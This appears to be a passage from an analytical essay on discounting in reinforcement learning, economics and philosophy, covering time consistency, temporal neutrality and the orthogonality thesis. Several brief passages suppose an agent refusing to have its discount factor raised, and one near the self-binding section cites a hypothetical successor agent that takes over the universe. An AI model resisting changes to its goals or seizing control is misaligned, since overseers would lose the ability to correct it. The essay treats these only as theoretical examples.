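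An agent may also gain nothing from a long horizon because it cannot see enough of its environment. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) studied this using the Blackwell discount factor, the threshold above which raising γ no longer changes the best policy. They generated 10,000 random environments with 10 states each and merged the states into fewer and fewer groups, with the agent able to distinguish only between groups. The threshold tended to fall as the number of groups fell. It was 0 when the agent could not distinguish any states, because the agent could not adapt its actions to its current state.

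They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with discount factors from 0 to 0.98. With accurate sensors, the agent with a factor of 0.98 earned the most reward. With moderate noise, agents with a lower factor could do better, and with heavy noise every agent failed.

The value of foresight also depends on how much the agent's actions affect later states. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* examines planners with accurate models, for which a shorter horizon saves computing time but risks worse plans. Lefebvre and Durand explain that one property limiting this loss is how little the choice of action affects which state comes next. If it has no effect, an agent with γ = 0 loses nothing.

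A planner may seem short-sighted even when its horizon is not the problem. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) studied a planner that used a learned model of its environment to reach goals. The planner succeeded 94% of the time when the goal was 25 steps away but only 26% when it was 100 steps away. Its scores for imagined states did not reflect how easily it could reach the goal from them. With a better score, it succeeded 98% of the time at both distances. The improvement depended on an accurate model, and with a less accurate one the new kind of score did worse than a simpler alternative.

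Using a low discount factor to compensate for an agent's ignorance can stop the agent from gathering the information it lacks. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) found this with factors of 0.9 to 0.95.

### Patient people with noisy forecasts

The economist Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that people neglect the future because "our telescopic faculty is defective". In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) turned this idea into a model of a person who cares equally about all times but can only estimate how good a future event will be.

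Before considering a particular event, the person knows that events of its kind have an average value of μ and a variance of $\sigma_u^2$. The person then imagines the event and gets an estimate $s=u+\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the event's true value and ε is a random error that averages 0. More distant events are harder to imagine, so the variance of the error grows with the delay $t$, and in the simplest case it equals $\sigma_\varepsilon^2t$.

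If both the values and the errors follow a normal distribution, the best estimate is a weighted average of $s$ and μ. Each gets a weight in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The share that goes to $s$ is therefore

$$D(t)=\frac{1/(\sigma_\varepsilon^2t)}{1/(\sigma_\varepsilon^2t)+1/\sigma_u^2}=\frac{1}{1+\alpha t},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_u^2},$$

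and the best estimate is $\mu+D(t)(s-\mu)$. Over many such choices the errors in $s$ cancel out, so the average estimate is $\mu+D(t)(u-\mu)$. If μ is 0, this is simply $D(t)\,u$, which has the same form as a discounted value. The person has no time preference but behaves, on average, like someone with hyperbolic discount weights.

With α = 0.1, the weight is 1/2 at a delay of ten steps and 1/11 at a hundred. On average, this person therefore values a reward of 2 in ten steps the same as a reward of 1 now. An observer who assumed geometric discounting would conclude that the person's γ was about 0.933, between those of the two copies of AIμ.

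Like other hyperbolic discounters, the person tends to switch from a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one as the two get closer. With α = 0.1 again, suppose the rewards are 1 and 1.5, and the second comes ten steps after the first. When the first is 20 steps away, the person's estimates average 0.33 and 0.375, so the person usually favours the larger reward. When the first is available immediately, the estimates average 1 and 0.75, and the person usually takes the smaller.

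For an agent with sliding hyperbolic weights, such a switch is a sign of time inconsistency. But Gabaix and Laibson's person switches because of new information, which Lattimore and Hutter's definition of consistency allows. The person also doesn't want to restrict their later choices, since their later self will have the same preferences and better estimates. Someone who knew the true values could still see that the switch was a mistake.

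The estimates shrink towards μ, which need not be 0. If μ = 1 and α = 0.1, an event worth 3 that is ten steps away seems to be worth 2, as one would expect from discounting. But an event worth 0.5 at the same distance seems to be worth 0.75, so the delay makes it more attractive. Gabaix and Laibson call this anti-discounting. A discount factor between 0 and 1 could not produce it, because it would always reduce the value of a good event.

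Imperfect foresight can also explain why the same animals seem patient in one setting and impatient in another. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden in which monkeys discounted rewards by about 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all in a computer foraging task with similar timing. A fixed taste for early rewards would not change so much with the presentation. The model also predicts that people who forecast better are more patient, which fits the finding that patience correlates with scores on intelligence tests.

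The model does not easily explain geometric discounting. For $D(t)$ to equal $\gamma^t$, the variance of the errors has to grow exponentially. With γ = 0.95 and a delay of 100 steps, it would have to be about 168 times the variance of the values themselves. Gabaix and Laibson call the assumptions this requires heroic. To isolate the effect of poor foresight, they assume that the person is perfectly patient, but they accept that real people may have time preferences too.

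### A task definition or an algorithm setting

Researchers in reinforcement learning treat the discount factor both as part of the agent's goal and as part of its method for reaching that goal, sometimes in the same paper. Amit and colleagues begin by saying that specifying a task involves choosing a suitable horizon, and later advise engineers to tune the discount factor for the best results.

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the discount function part of the task. In her framework, the environment consists only of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states. A task adds rewards, a discount function and a few other elements, so many tasks can share one environment. The discount can differ between transitions, and setting it to 0 at a transition marks the end of an episode.

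White illustrates this with a simulated taxi that has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. Each step gives a reward of −1, and turning carries an extra penalty, which is larger with a passenger on board. If the discount is 0 at the moment of pickup, the taxi ignores everything afterwards, so it arrives at the pickup facing an inconvenient direction and gets a total of −8. With a discount of 0.1 at pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it prepares for the second leg and gets −7.7. Formally the discount belongs to the task, but White compares the two discounts by the undiscounted total, much as Jiang and colleagues compare guidance factors by a separate score.

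Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that for an agent that runs indefinitely, the real objective should be average reward. Averaging a policy's discounted value over every moment of the agent's life counts each reward once at full weight, once with weight γ from the moment before, once with weight γ² from the moment before that, and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ) for every reward, so the policy's score is its average reward multiplied by a constant. γ therefore doesn't affect which policy scores best, and Naik and colleagues conclude that it becomes "a hyper-parameter of the algorithm", meaning a setting that engineers tune.

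They immediately warn that common algorithms choose whatever has the highest discounted value from the current state, rather than maximising this lifelong average. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. The later reward is worth 2γ⁵, which is more than 1 only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.87. They write that for such algorithms the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved".

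Naik and colleagues have a further objection to putting the discount in the objective. The best policy is usually defined as the one with the highest discounted value in every state. When there are too many states to list, an agent has to use a compact approximation, such as a neural network, that cannot represent every policy. Among the policies it can represent, one may be better in some states and another in others, so that none is best. Average reward avoids this problem by giving each policy a single number. But it also gives no weight to rewards in any finite period, so choosing it as the objective is itself a decision about how much different times matter.

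Recent papers remain divided. *XQCfD* (2026) uses a rule of thumb that sets 1/(1−γ) to a fifth of an episode's length, while keeping γ between 0.95 and 0.995, so a 200-step episode gets γ = 0.975. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls discounting a heuristic and warns that the best discounted plan may never reach a reachable goal. For example, if waiting costs 1 per step and reaching the goal costs 12 once, an agent with γ = 0.9 never sets out, because the discounted cost of waiting forever is only 10.

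*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to favour shorter reasoning. In one of its examples, some policies always succeed, and another finishes sooner but succeeds only some of the time. If the discount factor γ is high enough, the best policy is the fastest one that always succeeds. The discount here expresses the designer's preference for saving steps without giving up success.

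### The discounting that remains

The competence view explains why a guidance factor differs from the factor used for scoring, but not why the scoring factor has the value it does. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the best guidance factor would approach 0.99 with unlimited data because they scored policies with 0.99. If they had scored with 0.5, it would have approached 0.5 instead. Amit and colleagues scored their robots by total reward, and Gabaix and Laibson gave their imaginary person equal concern for all times. In each case, the researchers chose the standard before measuring how far an agent fell short of it.

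The two copies of AIμ have no such gap, because their forecasts contain no noise and their plans involve no overfitting, yet they still disagree about whether to wait.

AIXI does have to learn, but its ignorance is not a reason for it to discount either. Jiang and colleagues' planner overfits because it treats its estimated model as exact. AIXI averages over every environment that fits its history, so its expected rewards already reflect its uncertainty about the distant future, much like the estimates made by the person in Gabaix and Laibson's model. Discounting for uncertainty would count that uncertainty twice. By AIXI's own beliefs, no guidance factor could give a higher expected score than the factor that defines the score.

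An agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.6 only because it has little data should accept a higher factor once it has more data, whereas the impatient copy of AIμ would refuse a higher factor.

Neither more data nor more computing power would lead the copy with γ = 0.9 to weight rewards equally regardless of when they arrive. Someone who thinks equal weighting is the right standard, and that the copy is therefore making a mistake, would have to show that caring less about later rewards is itself unreasonable.

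## The view that reason fixes the form of time preference

Many philosophers think that caring less about later rewards is unreasonable. Most economists allow any degree of impatience, provided that the mere passage of time never makes people change their minds. Preston Greene's *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* explains the difference with a choice of cookies. Someone prefers one cookie now to two tomorrow, mainly because it comes sooner, but would rather have two cookies in eight days than one in seven. The philosophers object to the first preference, while the economists object only to holding both, because in a week the person will want to reverse the second choice. On a third, permissive view, it is not irrational to hold either preference or both.

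Economists hold that reason fixes the form of time preference, while the rate is part of the agent's goal. Both copies of AIμ meet this view's requirement of time consistency because their weights are geometric, but they fail the test of temporal neutrality, which requires equal concern for all times.

### Fixed and moving horizons

In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2019) asked whether AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable. He was doubtful, partly because engineers can build an agent that ignores everything beyond the next few moments, which makes rationality look like a design choice. In the comments, he suggested that an AI system with a horizon of a million years might pursue its goals very competently and still be irrational in some sense.

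Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the system sounded rational and competent to him. Krueger then shortened the horizon to 10⁻⁸ seconds. Shah gave the same answer and added only that he found the agent's preferences weird.

Shah and Krueger turned out to be thinking of different agents. Shah's agent cares about a fixed five-second period, so after two seconds it cares only about the remaining three, and eventually it cares about nothing. Krueger's agent always cares about the next five seconds, like AIXI with a moving window. Once Shah saw this, he agreed that Krueger's agent has inconsistent preferences and that it seemed "both less rational and less competently goal-directed".

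Shah's judgements match the economists' view. He treats the length of the horizon, however short, as a matter of preference, but regards a horizon that keeps moving as a defect. He was only reporting how the two agents seemed to him, whereas economists support the distinction with an argument about trades.

### Trades that leave an inconsistent agent worse off

Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, gives an example of the argument. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 units on Wednesday. By Tuesday, she values it at only 0.2, because she becomes much less willing to wait as Wednesday gets close.

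On Monday a trader offers Alice 30 extra units on Thursday for 20 of her units on Wednesday. She values the 30 units at 24, so she accepts. On Tuesday the trader offers her 10 extra units on Wednesday for 40 on Thursday. Those 40 are now worth only 8 to her, so she accepts again. She ends up with 50 units on each day instead of 60.

This cannot happen to a consistent agent, even a very impatient one. If the agent values a Thursday unit at the same fraction of a Wednesday unit on both Monday and Tuesday, every trade it accepts raises the same weighted total. Having less on both Wednesday and Thursday would lower that total.

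Ahmed notes that Alice accepts both trades even if she knows what is coming. She does so because of the values she gives to the four possible outcomes.

| Trades accepted | Units on Wednesday and Thursday | Value to Alice on Monday | Value to Alice on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60, 60 | 108 | 72 |
| Monday's only | 40, 90 | 112 | 58 |
| Tuesday's only | 70, 20 | 86 | 74 |
| Both | 50, 50 | 90 | 60 |

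By Monday's weights, Alice gains 4 units by accepting Monday's trade, whatever she does on Tuesday. By Tuesday's weights, she gains 2 units by accepting Tuesday's trade, whatever she did on Monday. But on each day she prefers making neither trade to making both. Her Monday and Tuesday selves are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both act selfishly than if neither does.

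The trades are therefore a stronger argument against inconsistent weights than right-or-up, the environment in which an agent with a two-step window postpones its reward forever. That agent can get 2/3 without changing its weights if it foresees what its later selves will do, whereas Alice loses in the trades even though she foresees everything.

The two-step agent would accept similar trades. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.5 at each of steps 2 and 3. At step 1 it will give up 0.4 at step 3 for an extra 0.1 at step 2, because step 3 is outside its window. At step 2 it counts both steps equally, so it will give up 0.3 at step 2 for 0.31 at step 3. It ends up with 0.3 at step 2 and 0.41 at step 3, both less than the 0.5 it first expected.

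### Whether being exploitable is irrational

In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender (2022) doubts that this kind of vulnerability makes a person irrational. To exploit Alice, a trader has to know when she will change her mind and what prices she will accept. Few people meet such a trader, and it may be reasonable to assume that one never will. An inconsistent person can also go a long time without behaving differently from a consistent one. Callender compares the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which are geometric, with 1, 0.5 and 0.24, which are not. If each period lasts decades, the difference may never matter.

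Competition also protects people like Alice. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved that in a competitive market no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, although a monopolist could exploit some of them. If other traders value Wednesday and Thursday equally, competition would push the price to one unit for one unit. At that price no trade changes Alice's total of 120 units, so she cannot end up with less on both days. An earlier version, Yariv and Laibson (2004), added transaction costs and found that exploitation is plausible only when people misjudge their own future behaviour.

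These replies work better for people than for AIXI, which has to cope with every computable environment. In some of those environments, an agent faces Alice's two choices without any trader or market. It might choose on Monday between two ways of planting a field and on Tuesday between two ways of harvesting it, with the same effects on its rewards as Alice's choices would have.

Callender also argues that requiring consistency is too demanding when people's tastes and circumstances change. If someone bought a bright orange car only because they had wanted one ten years earlier, we would find this strange rather than rational. He cites a field experiment in rural Nigeria by Janssens and colleagues, in which participants chose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, then chose again at a later date. The choices of 43.4% of participants were inconsistent. Some of the inconsistency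 was associated with unexpected falls in income, which are a good reason to want money sooner.

But Lattimore and Hutter's definition of consistency already allows an agent to respond to new information. The two-step agent changes its mind even though it has learned nothing new and its rewards are exactly what it expected. Callender's reasons for excusing people don't apply to an ideal agent of this kind.

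The prisoner's dilemma raises a more serious difficulty. Game theorists usually regard both prisoners as rational when they defect, even though each would do better if both cooperated. If Alice on Monday and Alice on Tuesday were two different people, the trades would show that their interests conflict, but not that either had made a mistake. To call Alice irrational, we have to add the premise that an agent should have one set of aims over time, which is very close to the conclusion the trades were meant to support.

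Strotz thought that people in conflict with their future selves could be rational, despite their inconsistency, as long as they took the conflict into account. On his view, the agent that postpones forever in right-or-up is irrational because it never foresees its own behaviour. Alice would be rational, provided she had considered every way of preventing the second trade.

Even if reason requires consistency, it does not require geometric discounting. Ahmed's example is an agent that gives each date a weight of 1/(1 + date). No trader can exploit this agent, because the weight of each date stays the same as time passes. The agent becomes more patient as it ages.

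Ahmed finds such an agent unsatisfactory for a different reason. He asks why how long someone has already lived should affect how much they care about the next ten days. The same question applies to Hutter's quadratic weights. Hutter could answer that growing patience helps the agent learn. That is a good reason for a designer to choose those weights, but it does not show that an agent with other weights is making a mistake.

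### Whether a capable agent would repair itself

An agent that understands its own inconsistency may want to remove it. Strotz described how one can commit oneself in advance, either by making a later change of mind impossible or by arranging a penalty for it. He began his paper with the passage from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus tells his crew to tie him more tightly if he begs for release.

Alice has a strong reason to do something similar. On Monday, she values the outcome of both trades at 90 and the outcome of the first trade alone at 112, so she would give up almost 22 units on Wednesday to make the second trade impossible.

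Whether an agent wants to bind itself depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). A hedonistic agent judges the future by the goals it will have then, so it has a reason to replace its goals with ones that any future would satisfy. An ignorant agent overlooks how self-modification affects its later actions, so it may or may not modify itself. A realistic agent foresees that effect and judges it by its present goals, so it has a reason to preserve them.

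The agent that postpones forever in right-or-up is like the ignorant agent. At step 1 it expects to go up at step 2 anyway, so it sees no benefit in binding itself. A realistic version foresees that it would keep waiting. If it can, it binds all its later selves to the weights it has at step 1, which are 1 for steps 1 and 2 and 0 for every later step. It then goes right at step 1 and up at step 2, and collects 2/3.

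Before the repair, this agent would have cared about the next two steps at every age. It is now consistent, but from step 3 onwards it cares about nothing. (Lattimore and Hutter's definition of a discount vector excludes this case by requiring some positive weight on the present or the future.) The repair turns Krueger's kind of agent, whose horizon keeps moving, into Shah's kind, whose horizon runs out.

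A commenter on Krueger's post described a similar result, in which an agent that cares only about the next hour builds a successor that cares only about the first hour after its own creation. Ages later, the successor has taken over the universe and devotes its resources to time travel and to the possibility that its clock is wrong.

A reply in the same thread pointed out that a completely myopic agent, which considers only its current decision, probably wouldn't build a successor at all. For example, an agent that counts only the present reward has inconsistent weights, because at step 1 it gives no weight to step 2 and at step 2 it gives step 2 all the weight. But binding its later selves would not increase its present reward, so it has no reason to bind them, however well it understands itself. This fits Krueger's suggestion that self-improvement may have limits. He compared self-improvement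 to counting, which never reaches infinity however many times one adds 1.

The result of self-binding also depends on when the agent can first do it. Suppose an agent has sliding hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on. If it binds itself at step 1, steps 100 and 101 keep the weights 1/100 and 1/101, so at step 100 it will discount a one-step delay by only about 1%. If it cannot bind itself until step 100, those steps get weights of 1 and 1/2, and it will discount the same delay by 50%. Both versions are consistent from then on, but the first is far more patient at step 100 only because it could bind itself sooner.

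Greater capability can therefore lead an agent to adopt consistent weights, if it cares about some later steps and has a way to commit itself to a plan. But it adopts the weights of whichever self first had the chance to commit, including that self's impatience. No argument for consistency shows why that self's weights should prevail. Strotz thought it irrational to follow an old plan just because it was once the best one, so the later selves have no reason of their own to follow it.

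Alice's two selves could compromise instead by valuing a Thursday unit at the same fraction of a Wednesday unit on both days. If that fraction were between 1/4 and 2/3, she would decline both trades, which both selves would prefer to accepting both. Each self would do as well with 0.3 as with 0.6, so these trades give Alice a reason to use the same fraction on both days but no reason to prefer one of those two values to the other.

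### Equal concern for all times

If reason requires temporal neutrality, it fixes the discount function, because neutrality allows only a discount factor of 1. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick wrote that his feelings next year should matter to him as much as his feelings next minute, if he could be equally sure of what they would be. John Rawls took the same position in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), writing that a mere difference in time is "not a rational ground for having more or less regard for" something. Both allowed people to discount for uncertainty but rejected pure time preference, which is caring less about a good only because it comes later.

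Early neoclassical economists mostly agreed. Callender quotes William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1871 that a person of "perfect good sense and foresight" would give future pleasures and pains the same force as present ones, apart from their uncertainty. Later economists stopped judging what people want and judged only whether their preferences were consistent. Greene suggests that they still disliked discounting, but that their new method let them criticise only inconsistency.

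Greene thinks the economists' position is unstable as a result. If two people may discount at different rates, it is hard to see why one person may not discount at different rates at different times. Callender had combined the argument about exploitation with the claim that position in time is arbitrary to make the best case he could for geometric discounting, which he then rejected. Greene replies that if position in time is arbitrary, nobody should discount at all. He compares Callender's case to arguing for a flat tax by quoting an anarchist who believes that all taxation is theft. Greene thinks that anyone willing to criticise the content of preferences should be a temporal neutralist, and that everyone else should accept inconsistent discounting too.

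Greene's main argument for neutrality is that a person who favours the near future prefers, for an arbitrary reason, a life that is worse overall by their own standards. This describes many people well. For example, someone who spends a fortune in one weekend may well agree on Monday that it was a bad way to live.

The argument is harder to apply to the impatient copy of AIμ. The copy gets a lower total reward by refusing to wait, but it judges outcomes only by its own weighted sum and never regrets its choice. Greene would have to use a standard the copy does not share to say that it chose the worse life, and the original question was whether reason requires the copy to adopt that standard.

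Callender objects to neutrality because pure time preference hardly exists. People age as time passes, and the two are hard to separate in a world with our laws of physics. Someone who cared about time alone would have to live in a world so unlike ours that we could learn little about our own preferences from theirs. Greene answers that a bad reason stays bad when it is mixed with good ones. The likelihood of food poisoning is a bad reason to choose a fish and chip shop, even for someone who also chooses it because it is cheap.

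This disagreement does not affect the impatient copy of AIμ, which does not age. Its preference for the earlier reward is a pure time preference, whether or not any human has ever had one.

Callender also argues that some arbitrary preferences are permissible. Suppose you can go to the opera on either of two otherwise identical evenings, one this month and one next month. You have to choose somehow, and there is nothing wrong with choosing the earlier one. But this supports only the use of time to break ties, and the impatient copy gives up half of its possible reward to avoid a delay.

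Podgorski remarks in *Rationality and Time Bias* that our ways of caring about time are surprisingly hard to justify. Parfit's justification for caring less about the distant future is probably the best known. It rests on our later selves being less closely connected to us. As he noted, this supports discounting for weaker connections, not for time itself. It gives AIμ no reason to discount, because AIμ's goals and abilities don't fade.

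Ahmed shows that even for people, Parfit's justification conflicts with consistency. Suppose a person loses 50% of their memories and 20% of their character traits each day (rates Ahmed admits are unrealistic), and that both kinds of connection matter equally. Moving a benefit from day 1 to day 2 then reduces its value to 68% of what it was, while moving it from day 2 to day 3 reduces it to 72%. The rates differ because memories disappear faster, so the remaining connections are increasingly character traits, which last longer. If the person discounts in this way every day, the relative weight of two given dates changes as they approach, and a trader can exploit the person as easily as they could exploit Alice.

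### Future-Tuesday indifference

The best-known example of a preference that seems irrational because of its content comes from Parfit, who imagined a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man has no false beliefs about pain or Tuesdays, but Parfit concluded that his preference is irrational because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain. This contradicts Hume's view that such a preference cannot be irrational.

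Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. If Parfit is right that "on a Tuesday" is no reason to care less about a pain, temporal neutralists can ask why "later" should be a better one. But the man's preferences are also inconsistent, which may explain some of our reaction to him.

We can remove the inconsistency by giving an agent a weight of 0 for every seventh step, at every age, and equal weights for all other steps up to a fixed end. This agent does not care about rewards on Tuesdays, even when it is Tuesday. Its weights are time-consistent, so it never changes its plans and no trader can exploit it. However, it will give up any reward on a Tuesday for a tiny reward on a Wednesday. The agent passes the economists' test, so anyone who still thinks it is irrational must believe that reason requires more than consistency.

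Humeans can accept that the agent is strange but deny that it is irrational. Sharon Street defended this kind of view in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She argued that what an agent has reason to do depends on its own values, and that a fully coherent person who didn't care about future Tuesdays would have no reason to start caring about them. On her view, we find such people bizarre because our own values are so unlike theirs, and our values could have been different.

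Street's reply works best for an agent that is coherent at every moment. Parfit's original man may not be, since he cares about Tuesday's pain on Tuesday and would then regret having chosen it. The agent that gives every seventh step a weight of 0 is coherent in this sense, and so is the impatient copy of AIμ.

Evolution could explain both kinds of preference. Animals that ignored danger one day in seven would have left few descendants, which may be why we find Future-Tuesday indifference absurd. Greene suggests that a preference for the near future may have evolved as a rule of thumb for judging probability, since distant rewards often fail to arrive. He and other neutralists use such explanations to undermine the preference, but a Humean can use the same approach against the intuition that Future-Tuesday indifference is irrational. The origin of an attitude does not settle whether it is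 reasonable unless we already know which attitudes reason requires.

### What this does to the orthogonality thesis

Requiring consistency would weaken the orthogonality thesis only slightly. It would rule out moving windows and sliding hyperbolic weights for ideal agents, but it would still allow any reward signal, any value of γ and any fixed list of weights, including one that gives no weight to rewards on Tuesdays.

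Even this restriction depends on what intelligence means. Alice predicts both trades correctly and chooses the best action available to her each day, so she could be inconsistent and still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense of skill at prediction and planning. Shah describes Krueger's agent as less competent, which suggests a stricter standard under which an intelligent agent must also pursue some goal effectively over time.

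Temporal neutrality would have a larger effect, because it would make irrational any final goal that gives less weight to later rewards just because they are later. That includes the goals of both copies of AIμ. But an agent can be irrational in this sense and still be excellent at prediction and planning, as Bostrom says of Parfit's man. To refute the orthogonality thesis, a neutralist would also have to show that a sufficiently intelligent agent would recognise the requirement and act on it. The impatient copy of AIμ could fully understand Sidgwick's argument and still not raise its γ.

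If neutrality applied to every ideal agent, the discount would no longer be a free choice, and AIXI would need only a reward signal. An agent with a known last step can be neutral by giving equal weight to every reward until then, but this doesn't work for an agent with an endless future, whose total reward can be infinite. Greene accepts a very slight preference for the near future only in this case. But in right-or-up, an agent with γ = 0.999 goes up at step 31 and one with γ = 0.99999 goes up at step 316, and neutrality gives no reason to prefer either value.

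## The view that time preference belongs to the environment

An agent with an endless future can treat all times equally if the total reward it can ever receive is limited. *Universal Intelligence* uses this idea to avoid choosing a discount. Legg and Hutter observe that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite and also defines a preference between earlier and later rewards. They want "a single definition of machine intelligence", but a definition that contains the discount parameter γ is a range of definitions, one for each value of γ. Quadratic weights would avoid this problem, but Legg and Hutter prefer a simpler solution. The agent adds up its rewards without weights, and the definition includes only reward-summable environments, whose total reward can never exceed 1. They write that the rewards in such an environment "now have the temporal preference already factored in".

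On this view the agent has no time preference of its own. It adds up whatever it receives, and the environment determines how much it can get early and how much late.

### Turning a discount into rewards

Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 at every step, and an agent discounts with γ = 0.9. To remove the discount, replace the reward at step $k$ with $0.1\times0.9^{k-1}$. The agent then receives 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and

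$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}0.1\times0.9^{k-1}=\frac{0.1}{1-0.9}=1.$$

About 65% of this total arrives in the first ten steps. Multiplying each reward $r_k$ by $\gamma_k/\Gamma_1$ achieves the same conversion for any list of weights with a finite sum. Under every policy, the plain sum of the new rewards equals the old discounted value at step 1. At each later step the two differ only by a constant factor, so the agent makes the same choices as before.

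Only time-consistent discounts can be converted this way, because an agent that simply adds up its rewards never changes the relative importance it gives to two dates. At step 1, an agent with a two-step window gives no weight to the reward at step 3, but at step 2 it gives that reward full weight. No single stream of rewards can reproduce both weightings.

One of the sample environments in *Universal Intelligence* shows how much impatience the rewards can contain. The agent can move up or down, and in cycle $k$ it earns $2^{-k}$ if its latest move differs from the one before. These are the rewards that the conversion produces from a reward of 1 per success and γ = 0.5. An agent that needs ten cycles to notice the pattern has missed all but about a thousandth of the possible reward. Legg and Hutter had rejected γ = 0.95 as too short-sighted, yet by their own formula this environment has a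 horizon of only 2 steps. (Other environments in the class fade far more slowly, and an agent that looks only two steps ahead will do badly in many of them.)

### Whether the rewards are part of the world

Lattimore and Hutter call this approach elegant and note that it allows far more complex preferences than a discount does. A discount gives all rewards on the same date the same weight. An environment can make the reward for eating fade by 10% per step and the reward for solving puzzles by 1%, or let a bottle of wine improve for twenty years and then spoil. But Lattimore and Hutter also see an advantage in an explicit discount, because it gives whoever controls the agent a direct way to adjust how short-sighted it is.

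This advantage is greater when the agent has to learn. If an engineer lowers AIXI's γ, AIXI's next choice reflects the change. If the engineer makes the rewards fade faster instead, AIXI has to learn this from experience, and it acts on its old expectations until it does.

Legg and Hutter also answer the objection that their limit on total reward is unrealistic. A game can easily have such a limit, but the universe has no rule about how much reward an agent may collect. They reply that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the environment, like the pain a person feels when touching something hot. A more accurate framework would include a separate "goal system" that interprets the environment and rewards the agent. The limit would then belong to the goal system, and they suggest geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to impose it.

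Even if this reply is correct, most of the goal view still holds. Suppose the two copies of AIμ choose between a reward of 0.5 now and a reward of 1 in ten steps. After the conversion, the copy with γ = 0.9 chooses between 0.050 and 0.035, and the copy with γ = 0.95 chooses between 0.025 and 0.030. Each takes the larger number, so they disagree only because their environments differ. The two environments have the same actions and observations and differ only in the reward signal, which AIXI's usual division assigns to the goal, so the conversion has moved the discount from one part of the goal to another.

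### Discounting as a chance of death

Time preference would depend on the world in a stronger sense if it reflected a real risk of losing the reward. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird waiting by a bush for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may arrive first and eat them all. If the crows are equally likely to come at any moment, the blackbird should discount the berries geometrically, at the rate at which crows arrive.

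The same reasoning applies to an agent that may die. If it has a 10% chance of dying after each step, it survives $t$ steps with probability $0.9^t$. It gets nothing after death, so a reward $r$ due after $t$ steps has an expected value of $0.9^t\,r$, the same as under γ = 0.9. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that an immortal agent that discounts by γ assigns the same value to every policy as an agent that never discounts but dies with probability 1−γ at each step. The mortal agent lives for 1/(1−γ) steps on average, so Legg and Hutter's effective horizon is its life expectancy.

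The equivalence holds only if the agent's actions cannot change the danger. If the mortal agent faces a 10% risk of death per step and the same choice as the two copies of AIμ, a reward of 1 now or 2 in ten steps, it takes the 1, like the immortal copy with γ = 0.9. It does so only because it might not live to collect the 2. If a shelter cut the risk to 5%, the later reward would be worth 1.20 to the mortal agent, so it would give up almost 0.20 to get the shelter. The immortal copy knows that it would get the later reward but cares less about it because of the delay, so it would refuse to have its γ raised to 0.95.

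Danger can therefore justify a discount only for an agent that faces it. Similarly, *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* notes that an account of human discounting based entirely on risk leaves out any dislike of waiting itself.

### An unknown risk

In 1998 Peter Sozou asked what happens when the risk is constant but the agent does not know how large it is. He measured risk by the hazard rate λ, for which the chance of surviving for a time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Suppose the agent thinks low rates more likely than high ones, with probability density $\frac1k e^{-\lambda/k}$, so that its average estimate is $k$. Its overall chance of surviving is the average over all the possible rates:

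$$s(t)=\int_0^\infty \frac1k e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{1+kt}.$$

These are hyperbolic weights. With $k$ = 0.1, the agent gives itself a 50% chance of surviving 10 steps and a 9% chance of surviving 100. If it knew the rate was 0.1, the figures would be 37% and 0.005%. The gap is so large at 100 steps because nearly all of the agent's chance of living that long comes from the possibility that its world is very safe.

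Sozou's agent keeps to its plans, unlike an agent with sliding hyperbolic weights. For example, it might choose between a reward of 1 in 20 steps and a reward of 1.5 in 30. At the start these are worth 0.333 and 0.375, so it prefers the larger. Surviving the first 20 steps is evidence that its world is fairly safe, so its estimate of the hazard rate falls from 0.1 to 0.033. The larger reward is now worth 1.125, against 1 for the smaller, so the agent still prefers it. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, explains why this works in general. The later weights are the original ones divided by the chance of having survived so far, which is the rescaling that Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires.

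Dasgupta and Maskin correctly object that Sozou's model cannot explain why people switch to the smaller reward as it gets close. They also claim that the model predicts the opposite, since the agent should become more willing to wait as its estimate of the risk falls. But a fully Bayesian agent allows for this fall when it makes its plan, so in the example it values the larger reward at 1.125 times the smaller one at both times.

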